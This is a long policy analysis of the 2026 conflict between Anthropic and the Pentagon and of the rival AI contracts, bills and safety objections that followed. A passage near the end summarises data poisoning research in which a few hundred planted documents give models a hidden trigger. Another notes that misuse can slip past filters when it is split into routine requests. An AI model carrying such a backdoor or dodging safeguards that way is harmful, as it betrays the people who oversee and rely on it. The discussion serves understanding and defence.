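The court was concerned that Anthropic could enforce contract terms through training. A soldier may discover a trained refusal in the middle of an operation, whereas lawyers can argue about a contract clause beforehand. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a critical defence system might "fail to engage" as expected. Anthropic could avoid this by putting its restrictions only in the contract, but it would then depend on the customer to obey them and have little means of checking compliance on a classified network.

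### Where the limits become vague

Under Amodei's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if it takes humans out of the loop "entirely". Suppose the officer who receives the ranked list of forty vehicles approves all forty in a minute without looking at any of them. A person is still in the loop, so the restriction, read literally, does not apply.

Surveillance has a similar grey area. Counterintelligence officers might begin with one foreign spy, then use Claude to examine every American the spy has called and everyone those people have called. At some point this becomes mass surveillance, but Amodei does not specify that point in his statement.

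Defenders can reply that the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, a term at least as vague, and that courts have worked out its meaning over many cases. A restriction on mass surveillance can also settle obvious cases, such as compiling files on the whole population, without settling every borderline one.

The comparison with courts is limited, though, because judges publish their reasons and their rulings bind both sides. Anthropic and the Pentagon would have to settle borderline cases in private, with the Pentagon holding the facts and Anthropic able to threaten to withdraw. Anthropic seems to expect this kind of negotiation, since its help page lists willingness to keep talking among the conditions for an exception. Relying on negotiation is a real drawback for a commander who wants to know beforehand what the software will do.

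### Selling to the military at all

Other critics think Anthropic concedes too much. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) mocks the conciliatory tone of Amodei's March statement, which said that the company and the department have far more in common than differences. The Intercept says the records it obtained show "an intimate relationship" between the military and all four leading developers, including Anthropic. A company that helps plan air strikes has already accepted that its product will help to kill people, so its two narrow exceptions may look more like a way to protect its reputation than a moral stand.

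Amodei believes that democracies need AI to defend themselves against autocracies, and he never claimed to oppose war. Someone with that view can consistently support an army while rejecting some of its methods, as soldiers do when they accept combat but refuse to torture prisoners. Supporters of the restrictions also don't have to share the company's wider aims, and many of the theologians among them say they don't.

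The critics have a better argument about reliability. If Claude makes too many mistakes to choose targets alone, it will also make mistakes when it drafts a target list for an officer. Anthropic relies on the officer to catch them, so its restriction on autonomous weapons protects civilians only as far as that check works.

### Former officials and theologians in October 2026

In September, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and the company's supporters then asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief that 17 former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed on 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan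 Rice.

The officials argued that the Pentagon had decided on the designation first and found its reasons afterwards. They warned that the designation would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards, because no company can promise to build its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They also thought the country would lose useful technology, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities.

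*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians urged a rehearing on the same day. The theologians argued that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching, so they support the limits themselves. The 17 former national security officials mainly defended a company's freedom to set limits without punishment, and someone could agree with them but think Anthropic chose the wrong limits.

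## The case for contract terms backed by technical safeguards

OpenAI's agreement of 27 February 2026 lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes", a term that Anthropic had refused. Yet OpenAI claims in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published a day later, that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

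OpenAI allowed the government any lawful use of its model but kept control of where the model runs and of the software around it, so that some uses should fail even if an official tries them. Its limits therefore don't depend only on the customer obeying a written ban. OpenAI says that other companies weakened their models' safeguards for security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, citing the New York Times, reports that the two sides settled the outline within 24 hours, while Anthropic was still negotiating. After a public backlash, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and went back to Emil Michael for stronger wording on surveillance. OpenAI announced the amendment on 2 March, although Axios' *Scoop* reported at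 the time that nobody had formally signed it. As of late July, OpenAI's page listed no later change, so the terms on hosting, filters and staff stand as OpenAI first described them. The amendment added the ban on intentional surveillance and the exclusion of intelligence agencies.

### The red lines and the contract's wording

OpenAI names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those made by a "social credit" system that scores citizens. Its spokesman Nate Evans repeated all three to The Intercept in September and said the signed agreement reflects them.

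OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than its red lines. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not bar the model from directing it. The contract leaves the same gap for the third red line, because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval under those rules. A social credit system that no statute or directive placed under human control would cross OpenAI's red line without breaching the published clause.

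The limits on OpenAI's models therefore depend largely on law and policy, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change could not loosen those limits. If so, the Pentagon conceded a lot, because Hegseth couldn't widen the permitted uses by rewriting a directive.

The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests both sides meant that version, at least for the testing the directive requires before deployment. But the clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, and the passage on intelligence work mentions only "applicable" directives. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended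 both since.

In *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies later. OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, has said that the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful on the day of signing, but OpenAI quotes no Pentagon statement agreeing with that reading. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the deal, objects that contracts don't usually work that way. It also points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at will but cannot change statutes, so the limits that rest on policy are the most exposed to change.

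OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon found the same threat of withdrawal intolerable when it came from Anthropic.

### Servers, filters and engineers

OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud. It won't install them on "edge" systems, which in military use could include aircraft and drones, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle take its orders from a cloud model, leaving only the filters and the contract to prevent this. The hosting rule also doesn't stop a cloud model from producing the analyst's ranked list of forty vehicles.

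OpenAI's part in a Pentagon contest for drone software gives a rough idea of the limits on what it was willing to do. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the company was bidding to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, but not to control the drones, integrate weapons or select targets.

The second technical safeguard is what OpenAI calls its safety stack, the layers of control between a model and its users. The stack includes classifiers, which are runtime filters that OpenAI runs and updates itself. They could stop an official who openly asks for a file on an American journalist. They would be less likely to catch a large project that someone has split into routine-looking requests, since a request to match two lists of phone locations may not reveal whose phones they are.

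OpenAI hasn't published what its classifiers look for in military use, and in March part of the system was still a plan. Nolan described the technical safeguards as ones the company "plans to build", and Altman conceded that OpenAI did not yet fully understand which safeguards it needed. TheZvi noted in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI's models were not yet ready for the classified networks. OpenAI promises never to supply models with their "guardrails off", but The Intercept found that the government had blacked out the description of the special "Mission Models" in the 27 February version of the contract. An earlier version had mentioned "minimal refusal rates".

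OpenAI also promises to place engineers with security clearances on site and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". A contract document of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and headquarters in the theatre of war. An engineer sitting near a targeting team might notice a forbidden use that the filters had missed. But the released text describes the engineers' job as helping officials install and use the system, and OpenAI doesn't say how many engineers there will be or whether they can halt a task.

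They would also be few in a workforce of three million. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI doubts that even a one-star general could report an abuse without Hegseth reassigning the general. OpenAI engineers at least have an employer outside the chain of command, though secrecy rules may limit what they can tell colleagues without clearances.

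These controls give OpenAI considerable power over military users. According to Goldman, Altman told his staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. A few days later he told them that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology, according to The Intercept, citing CNBC. These statements conflict if a filter blocks an order that Hegseth considers lawful. The published terms don't specify who would prevail in that case, and if OpenAI would, it has the kind of veto that the Pentagon's defenders object to.

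It is therefore puzzling that the Pentagon accepted this arrangement days after rejecting Anthropic's. The form of the agreement may have mattered, since OpenAI accepted the principle that all lawful uses should be allowed and Anthropic didn't. Bad feeling probably played a part too. An OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly with his blog posts, and a Pentagon official, speaking to Axios, accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't get the same deal.

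### The clause against intentional surveillance

The original agreement prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios noted that this would have left the government free to use location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers. Under the amendment, the Pentagon's version "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The amendment also states the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially bought personal data.

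On a plain reading, the new clause is broader than Anthropic's restriction. It drops the word "mass", so it would cover deliberately following a single American. It also seems to forbid something the law allows, because Jain says agencies may lawfully buy such data in bulk and have AI analyse it. An official who wanted to trace protesters through purchased phone location data would have to use another company's model.

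The clause's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", are ambiguous. They may mean only that the ban accords with the Constitution and the statutes it lists, or they may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The Pentagon has a good reason to prefer the second reading, since a literal ban on monitoring any American would keep ChatGPT out of a lawful investigation of one suspected spy. But the second reading would leave the sentence about purchased data adding almost nothing, which counts in OpenAI's favour if the two sides ever argue about it in court.

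The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract leaves a different gap, because an agency that watches foreigners also picks up messages from Americans in touch with them, which officials call incidental collection. The former Pentagon AI official called the qualifier "the get out of jail free card". Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, argued before the amendment that the agreement "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance", because it accepts an executive order that permits this kind of collection abroad. The Intercept recalls that in 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans, and added "Not wittingly". Leaked documents soon showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

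A qualifier like this is hard to avoid. An analyst searching foreign messages can't know in advance which ones involve Americans, so without the qualifier the analyst would breach the contract by accident. A better clause would also limit what the analyst may do with Americans' data after finding it, but the published text has no such limit.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, thinks the word "surveillance" is the problem, because he doubts that Pentagon lawyers would apply it to a model that builds dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. His political group, which campaigns for AI regulation, takes money from Anthropic, so he is not a neutral critic. The amendment expressly mentions purchased data, which weakens his point about commercial databases, but it doesn't mention records that the government already holds.

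A company that relies on existing law as a safeguard needs to know what the law permits, and OpenAI's handling of the issue did not inspire confidence that it does. When someone asked Mulligan online whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, she answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept points to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the department as one of the agencies collecting such data.

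### Keeping the NSA out

OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which intercepts communications, will not use the company's services under this agreement. This would keep the model away from the analysts with the largest stores of intercepted messages, but not necessarily from similar work elsewhere in the department. Before the amendment, Nolan pointed out that a military agency could analyse purchased data under the laws for military operations even if the contract excluded work under the laws for intelligence agencies. Jain told her that such an exclusion would narrow the possible uses but "doesn't solve the problem".

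The published wording doesn't clearly exclude Cyber Command, for example, because it is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the command already had an active contract with OpenAI when the company announced the amendment. Paul Nakasone, who sits on OpenAI's board, used to head both Cyber Command and the NSA.

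The exclusion is also easy to undo. OpenAI's page says that serving the intelligence agencies would take a "new agreement", while Altman called the change "a follow-on modification". The two sides reworked the surveillance terms within days of the first announcement. Mulligan has said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, supported the amendment but wants new rules to go through the democratic process before intelligence agencies get access, so that the public doesn't have to rely on trusting AI companies.

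Carson doesn't believe the exclusion is in the contract, because it would stop the military from using the model for urgent intelligence analysis during the war with Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the contract could settle such doubts. He suggested that OpenAI might know its red lines are "fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but then told a critic that she didn't feel obliged to share contract language. Altman answered that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders, but this offers little protection against uses that officials consider constitutional and that OpenAI never learns about.

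### What Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms as OpenAI. Google's agreement for classified work, which followed in late April, seems to give Google much less control. The agreement's text is not public, and most of what is known comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google accepted all lawful uses and agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its own.

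eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main restriction. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, unless people oversee and control it appropriately. "Should" usually expresses an expectation in a contract, while the "shall" in OpenAI's amendment creates a duty. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google's clause would accept mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody suitable supervised it. The contract adds that Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, dismissed the restriction as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

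Google replies that it remains committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight. It has also set limits by choosing which projects it works on. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal keeps Google's engineers off one project but doesn't restrict what the Pentagon does with Gemini on a classified network.

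xAI went furthest. It accepted the "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems before OpenAI signed, as a defence official confirmed to Axios for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), and no exception to it has become public. xAI was also the only frontier company to bid for the full drone contest. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks of Grok on classified systems, citing reports of weak safeguards and of hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had turned up on Google. SpaceX, which merged with xAI early in 2026, won a Pentagon contract for classified networks in May, although SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which AI products the new contracts covered.

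## The case for limits in statute, and for keeping the models out

The law is now the only publicly known limit on the Pentagon's use of Grok. Supporters of legislation think the limits should have been in statute from the start. OpenAI and the Pentagon reworked their contract within days, and Anthropic's usage policy applies only to Anthropic's customers. A statute would apply to every model the Pentagon uses, and Congress would have to vote in public to loosen it.

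Statutory limits are also consistent with the Pentagon's principle that elected representatives should decide how the country fights, so officials who invoke it would have little ground to object to them. A new ban would narrow every contract for "all lawful uses" at once, with no negotiation. Only Congress can resolve Amodei's complaint that the law had not caught up with AI.

A smaller group of critics doubts that better rules would help. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks general-purpose models should be kept out of targeting because they are unfit for it, no matter who governs them.

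### What the Senate committee approved

The executive can change its own rules quickly. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which President Trump updated in June 2026. A Trump memorandum calls for "maintaining rigorous oversight" of AI but doesn't specify who would provide it, as Small Wars Journal (2026) points out. "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems," a critic named Tsotniashvili told the journal.

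The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version of the rules on 10 June, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the language largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The language also borrows heavily from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly.

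The committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Commanders and operators would have to be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need a way to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The record-keeping requirement would be hard for a language model to meet, because the reasons it gives for an answer may not reflect how it reached it.

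The text also bans using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to forbid. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports two more bans, one on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" and one on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States.

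The bill is not anti-military, since the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also assigned much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

### The waivers

The Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, shows in detail how such rules would work. The committee followed it closely but not word for word, so the exceptions below come from the original bill.

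| Rule | Exception or waiver |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon reviews each system before development and again before use | A review stays valid for three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant" |
| Lawyers update their review before the system goes into use | The under secretary for research and engineering may waive this "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for "compelling national interest" |
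| People exercise judgement, monitor the system and can switch it off | Ten categories are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, non-lethal cyber tools, unarmed platforms, mines and systems that are not weapons |
| An operator monitors the weapon continuously | The defence secretary may exempt a weapon he finds safer and more reliable than supervised ones, unless a congressional defence committee objects within 30 days |
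| No tracking or profiling of people in the United States without a warrant | "Activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law" are exempt |
| All the bans, including the one on nuclear launch | Another statute may provide otherwise |

Some of these exceptions are sensible. A crew facing several hundred drones could let its defences fire at them under supervision, which answers much of the Pentagon's argument about emergencies. The exemption for unmonitored weapons also requires a fully autonomous weapon to do better than the supervised alternative, whereas Amodei never gave a test for when such a weapon is good enough. However, the defence secretary would judge whether a weapon meets that test, and Anthropic's restriction has no such exemption.

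The surveillance exception is much harder to defend. An agency that buys phone location records from a broker would claim to be acting in accordance with applicable law, and the ban would then add little to existing law. The opening words of OpenAI's surveillance clause create the same problem. The Arms Control Association finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

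The exemption for systems "that are not weapon systems" could matter most for frontier models. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the exemption covers a language model that ranks forty vehicles for an analyst, because the model doesn't fire anything. A court might reject that argument, since the bill elsewhere expressly covers any "artificial intelligence capability".

The central phrase is also still vague. Directive 3000.09 has long required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them. Coons and Reed define two levels by how dangerous a malfunction would be, but they don't say how much judgement a person must exercise at either, so the officer who approves forty vehicles in a minute might comply. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) describes a power to supervise or stop the use of force, but qualifies the resulting human responsibility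 with "when appropriate given system design". The designer of a weapon that nobody can recall could cite those words to defend it.

The under secretary for research and engineering, who would also conduct the reviews, is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic and OpenAI. The three-year validity period is long given Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release. If each new version counts as a "substantially similar variant" of the last, one review could cover dozens of models that behave differently.

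### The House bill and incident reports

The House version deals more with speed and record-keeping. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a framework for bringing AI models onto Pentagon platforms faster, and a programme to "identify, track, analyze, and remediate" AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Representative Jill Tokuda drafted an *Amendment to H.R. 8800* that would require human approval before a service member operates any weapon, but would let the defence secretary waive the requirement. Don Beyer's separate *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) calls for "appropriate levels of human command responsibility", which only replaces one vague term with another.

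The Senate committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the most useful parts of either bill, since airlines learned much from reporting near misses. But the Pentagon would be recording its own incidents, and it might leave out forbidden uses in which the system worked as intended, because those are not malfunctions.

Suppliers might see other things, such as officials misusing their models. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's full bill, has a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Going by that title, the section concerns disloyal or careless people with inside access. Reporting misuse by officials would need a different duty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking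 the FRONTIER Act, which is separate from the defence bill, to expand safety-incident reporting.

### After the midterm elections

None of this is law yet. The House narrowly passed its bill on 22 July. The Senate never began debating its own bill, because a motion to proceed failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats blocked the motion, and that their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not the AI provisions.

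Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The outgoing Congress can still pass a compromise, which committee staff have been negotiating. If it doesn't, the bills expire on 3 January 2027 and the work starts again, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The law firm lists a new command for robots and limits on contractors' share buybacks among the unresolved differences, but it doesn't list any dispute over human control of weapons.

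By 2 December the talks were nearing their end. *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams, mentions reports that party leaders might attach the defence bill to a bill funding the government, whose money runs out on 11 December. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expects defence policy and spending to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Combining the bills would tie the AI rules to a harder argument, because Democrats want the funding bill to restrict offensive operations against Iran, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026).

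Supporters of statutory limits might do better to wait until January, when Reed, who co-wrote the Senate language, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee and could tighten it. But Trump could veto a stand-alone bill, and the Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The annual defence bill is slow, but it is harder to veto because everyone needs it to pass, so it may still be the best route.

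### Whether a statute would bind the president

Presidents have often claimed that their constitutional role as commander in chief lets them disregard laws that interfere with national defence. The most relevant example involves the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required court orders for certain wiretaps inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, while the Act was still in force, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without such orders. The *New York Times* revealed the programme four years later.

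Congress has strong legal grounds to limit how the government uses AI. The Constitution gives it the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he defies Congress. But a court can apply that principle only if somebody brings a case, which is unlikely when surveillance is secret.

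One weakness of the Coons–Reed bill is that it lets a single congressional committee block an exemption for an unmonitored weapon by objecting. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision this way and must pass a law instead. A defence secretary could therefore treat the committee's objection as advice and go ahead with the exemption.

Congress can enforce limits more firmly through funding. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes both chambers as trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and notes that the Senate bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Two sections of that bill limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering. They don't appear to concern AI, but Congress could attach the same penalty to a missed safety review, and nobody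 would need to sue to enforce it.

To act on a missed review, Congress would first have to know about it. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* already requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver under Directive 3000.09. Contractors could also inform Congress, but late in 2026 Trump ordered them to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

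So a statute probably wouldn't stop a determined president acting in secret, at least for some years, and neither would a company's contract. But a statute can change the behaviour of everyone the president depends on. Military lawyers would have to advise against a forbidden use, and officers would have grounds to refuse the order. A supplier that turned down the work would be obeying Congress, which is much easier to defend than overruling officials on its own authority. The next administration could also prosecute violations.

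An American statute would not bind other countries' armed forces, and governments have discussed a common rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The talks in Geneva, held under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons, require consensus, so any one country can block a result. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, and Russia was among the three opposed. The Geneva group's mandate was only to agree on "elements of an instrument" by a review conference in 2026, and it left open whether the instrument would be binding. Even a strong agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover a language model that suggests targets to a human officer.

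### The safety engineers' objection

Khlaaf begins with how engineers treat other machines that can kill people. Before an aircraft control system enters service, its makers define what it must do and in which conditions, work out how each part could fail, and show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Regulators expect the odds of a failure that would destroy an airliner to be about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't show that a failure is that rare, so engineers also rely on knowing how the system works.

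Testing is almost the only way to establish how reliable a language model is. Nobody can list everything a user might type, and a small change in wording can change the answer. To be 95% confident that a model marks a civilian object as a target less than once in 10,000 requests, the Pentagon would need about 30,000 independent tests without one such error, all representative of the war in which it will use the model. It would have to test again for each new version of the model, and for each new war, because the terrain and the enemy would be different.

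In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies of replacing these established methods with looser ideas of "AI safety". They think talk of an arms race has led officials to accept risks in AI that they would reject in any other military system. Hegseth's tolerance of "imperfect alignment" is close to the acceptance of risk they describe.

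Their other objection concerns where the models come from. *Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier paper by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that commercial models give an enemy new ways into military systems. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text and images from the public internet, where anyone can plant material. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in two widely used datasets by buying expired web domains for $60.

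An enemy may need to plant very little material to tamper with a model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could give a hidden flaw to both a small model and one about twenty times larger. A trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't prove that an enemy could make a frontier model overlook one type of missile launcher, because the models tested were far smaller and gibberish is easier to notice than such an omission. But it does show why a classified network offers little protection, since the tampering would happen before the model arrived.

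*Mind the Gap* also points out that the training data contains personal information about ordinary people, which a model may draw on for surveillance or targeting. It proposes insulating military AI from commercial models and keeping personal data out of both. The Pentagon could still build narrow AI systems from data whose origin it knows, and test each on a fixed task, such as finding tanks in aerial photographs.

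The Red Cross supports part of this case. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it asks states to ban those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. A weapon that relied on today's language models for its decisions would have great trouble passing the first test. But the Red Cross does not ask for a general ban on AI that advises commanders. It wants such tools to support human judgement without replacing it, which is closer to the Senate committee's position than to Khlaaf's.

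### Objections to keeping the models out

The best objection to Khlaaf's position seems to be that soldiers make mistakes too, and no army tests its analysts to aviation standards. If a model with a person checking it makes fewer errors than a tired person alone, keeping it out could lead to more civilian deaths. This objection depends on evidence about particular tasks. Her side can reply that different analysts make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one model affects every headquarters that uses it, and that an analyst can face an investigation over a mistake.

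It would be hard to say where "targeting" begins. Models summarise messages and flag suspicious ships long before anyone draws up a target list, and the Chinese merchant ship that American forces nearly boarded shows how an error in ordinary analysis can lead to the use of force. A ban that covered only the final list would not prevent such errors, and extending it to all intelligence analysis would prevent them but also end the cheap and fairly safe uses that make the models attractive.

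A strict statute could settle this question one use at a time. The Coons–Reed bill requires plans to test a system to "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". If an independent office applied those words as aviation regulators would, language models might fail the test for targeting but pass it for travel claims, and Khlaaf would get most of what she wants without a ban. That outcome looks unlikely with Michael as the reviewer and a much smaller test office.

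Critics of exclusion also warn that if careful companies leave, careless ones will take their place. This is a convincing objection to one company withdrawing, since the Pentagon found other models when it fell out with Anthropic. It is a much weaker objection to a law that keeps every supplier's general-purpose models out of the same work.

A law can't stop rival states from using such models. If the models speed up planning as much as American officials claim, an army without them could lose battles it would otherwise have won. Khlaaf answers that an enemy gains more from an American system it can corrupt than from one that doesn't exist. That is persuasive if tampering with frontier models is practical and hard to detect, which researchers have so far shown only in part. The argument about rivals also has a gap, because it assumes that the models help, and faster planning doesn't help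 an army that strikes the wrong building.

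## Whether existing law already forbids the feared uses

If American law already forbids mass surveillance and unsupervised killing, a company that agrees to "all lawful uses" gives up very little. Sam Altman made roughly this case when he announced OpenAI's deal, writing in a post quoted by The Intercept that the Pentagon agrees with his company's principles and "reflects them in law and policy". Amodei believes the law still permits some mass surveillance. If he were wrong, the Pentagon would have lost almost nothing by accepting his restriction on it. The Pentagon's defenders can answer that it objected to a supplier enforcing the rule, regardless of what the rule said.

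Altman's phrase also conflates law with policy, although the Pentagon can change its own policy whenever it likes. A good deal of law governs surveillance of Americans, but it has a large gap. The limits on autonomous weapons are mostly policy.

### How the government may obtain information

The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so the government usually needs a warrant to search someone's home, phone or messages. For decades the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires police to get a warrant before demanding a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The justices said they were not deciding how the ruling applies to national security.

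Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government generally has to persuade a special court that the target of a wiretap inside the United States is probably working for a foreign power. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies such as email providers, and the court approves general procedures each year instead of individual targets. The agencies also get those foreigners' conversations with Americans. Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024 for only two years. A lapse would stop new collection but would not delete the messages already collected.

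Most American spying abroad falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. Agencies do not need a court's approval for this spying, but the attorney general must approve each agency's procedures for handling the information it collects about Americans. A president can amend the order without asking Congress.

An agency can also buy people's locations and browsing histories from brokers. As Samir Jain told Nolan, no law currently restricts such purchases or AI analysis of the data.

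The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to a 2021 *New York Times* report cited by The Intercept. The lawyers reasoned that *Carpenter* applies when the government forces a company to hand over records, not when it buys what anyone else could buy. Critics answer that buying the records exposes the person being tracked just as much. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already forbade the purchases.

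### Data the government already holds

Agencies are more likely to use a language model to read material they have already obtained than to carry out wiretaps. The law regulates that reading much less than the wiretapping.

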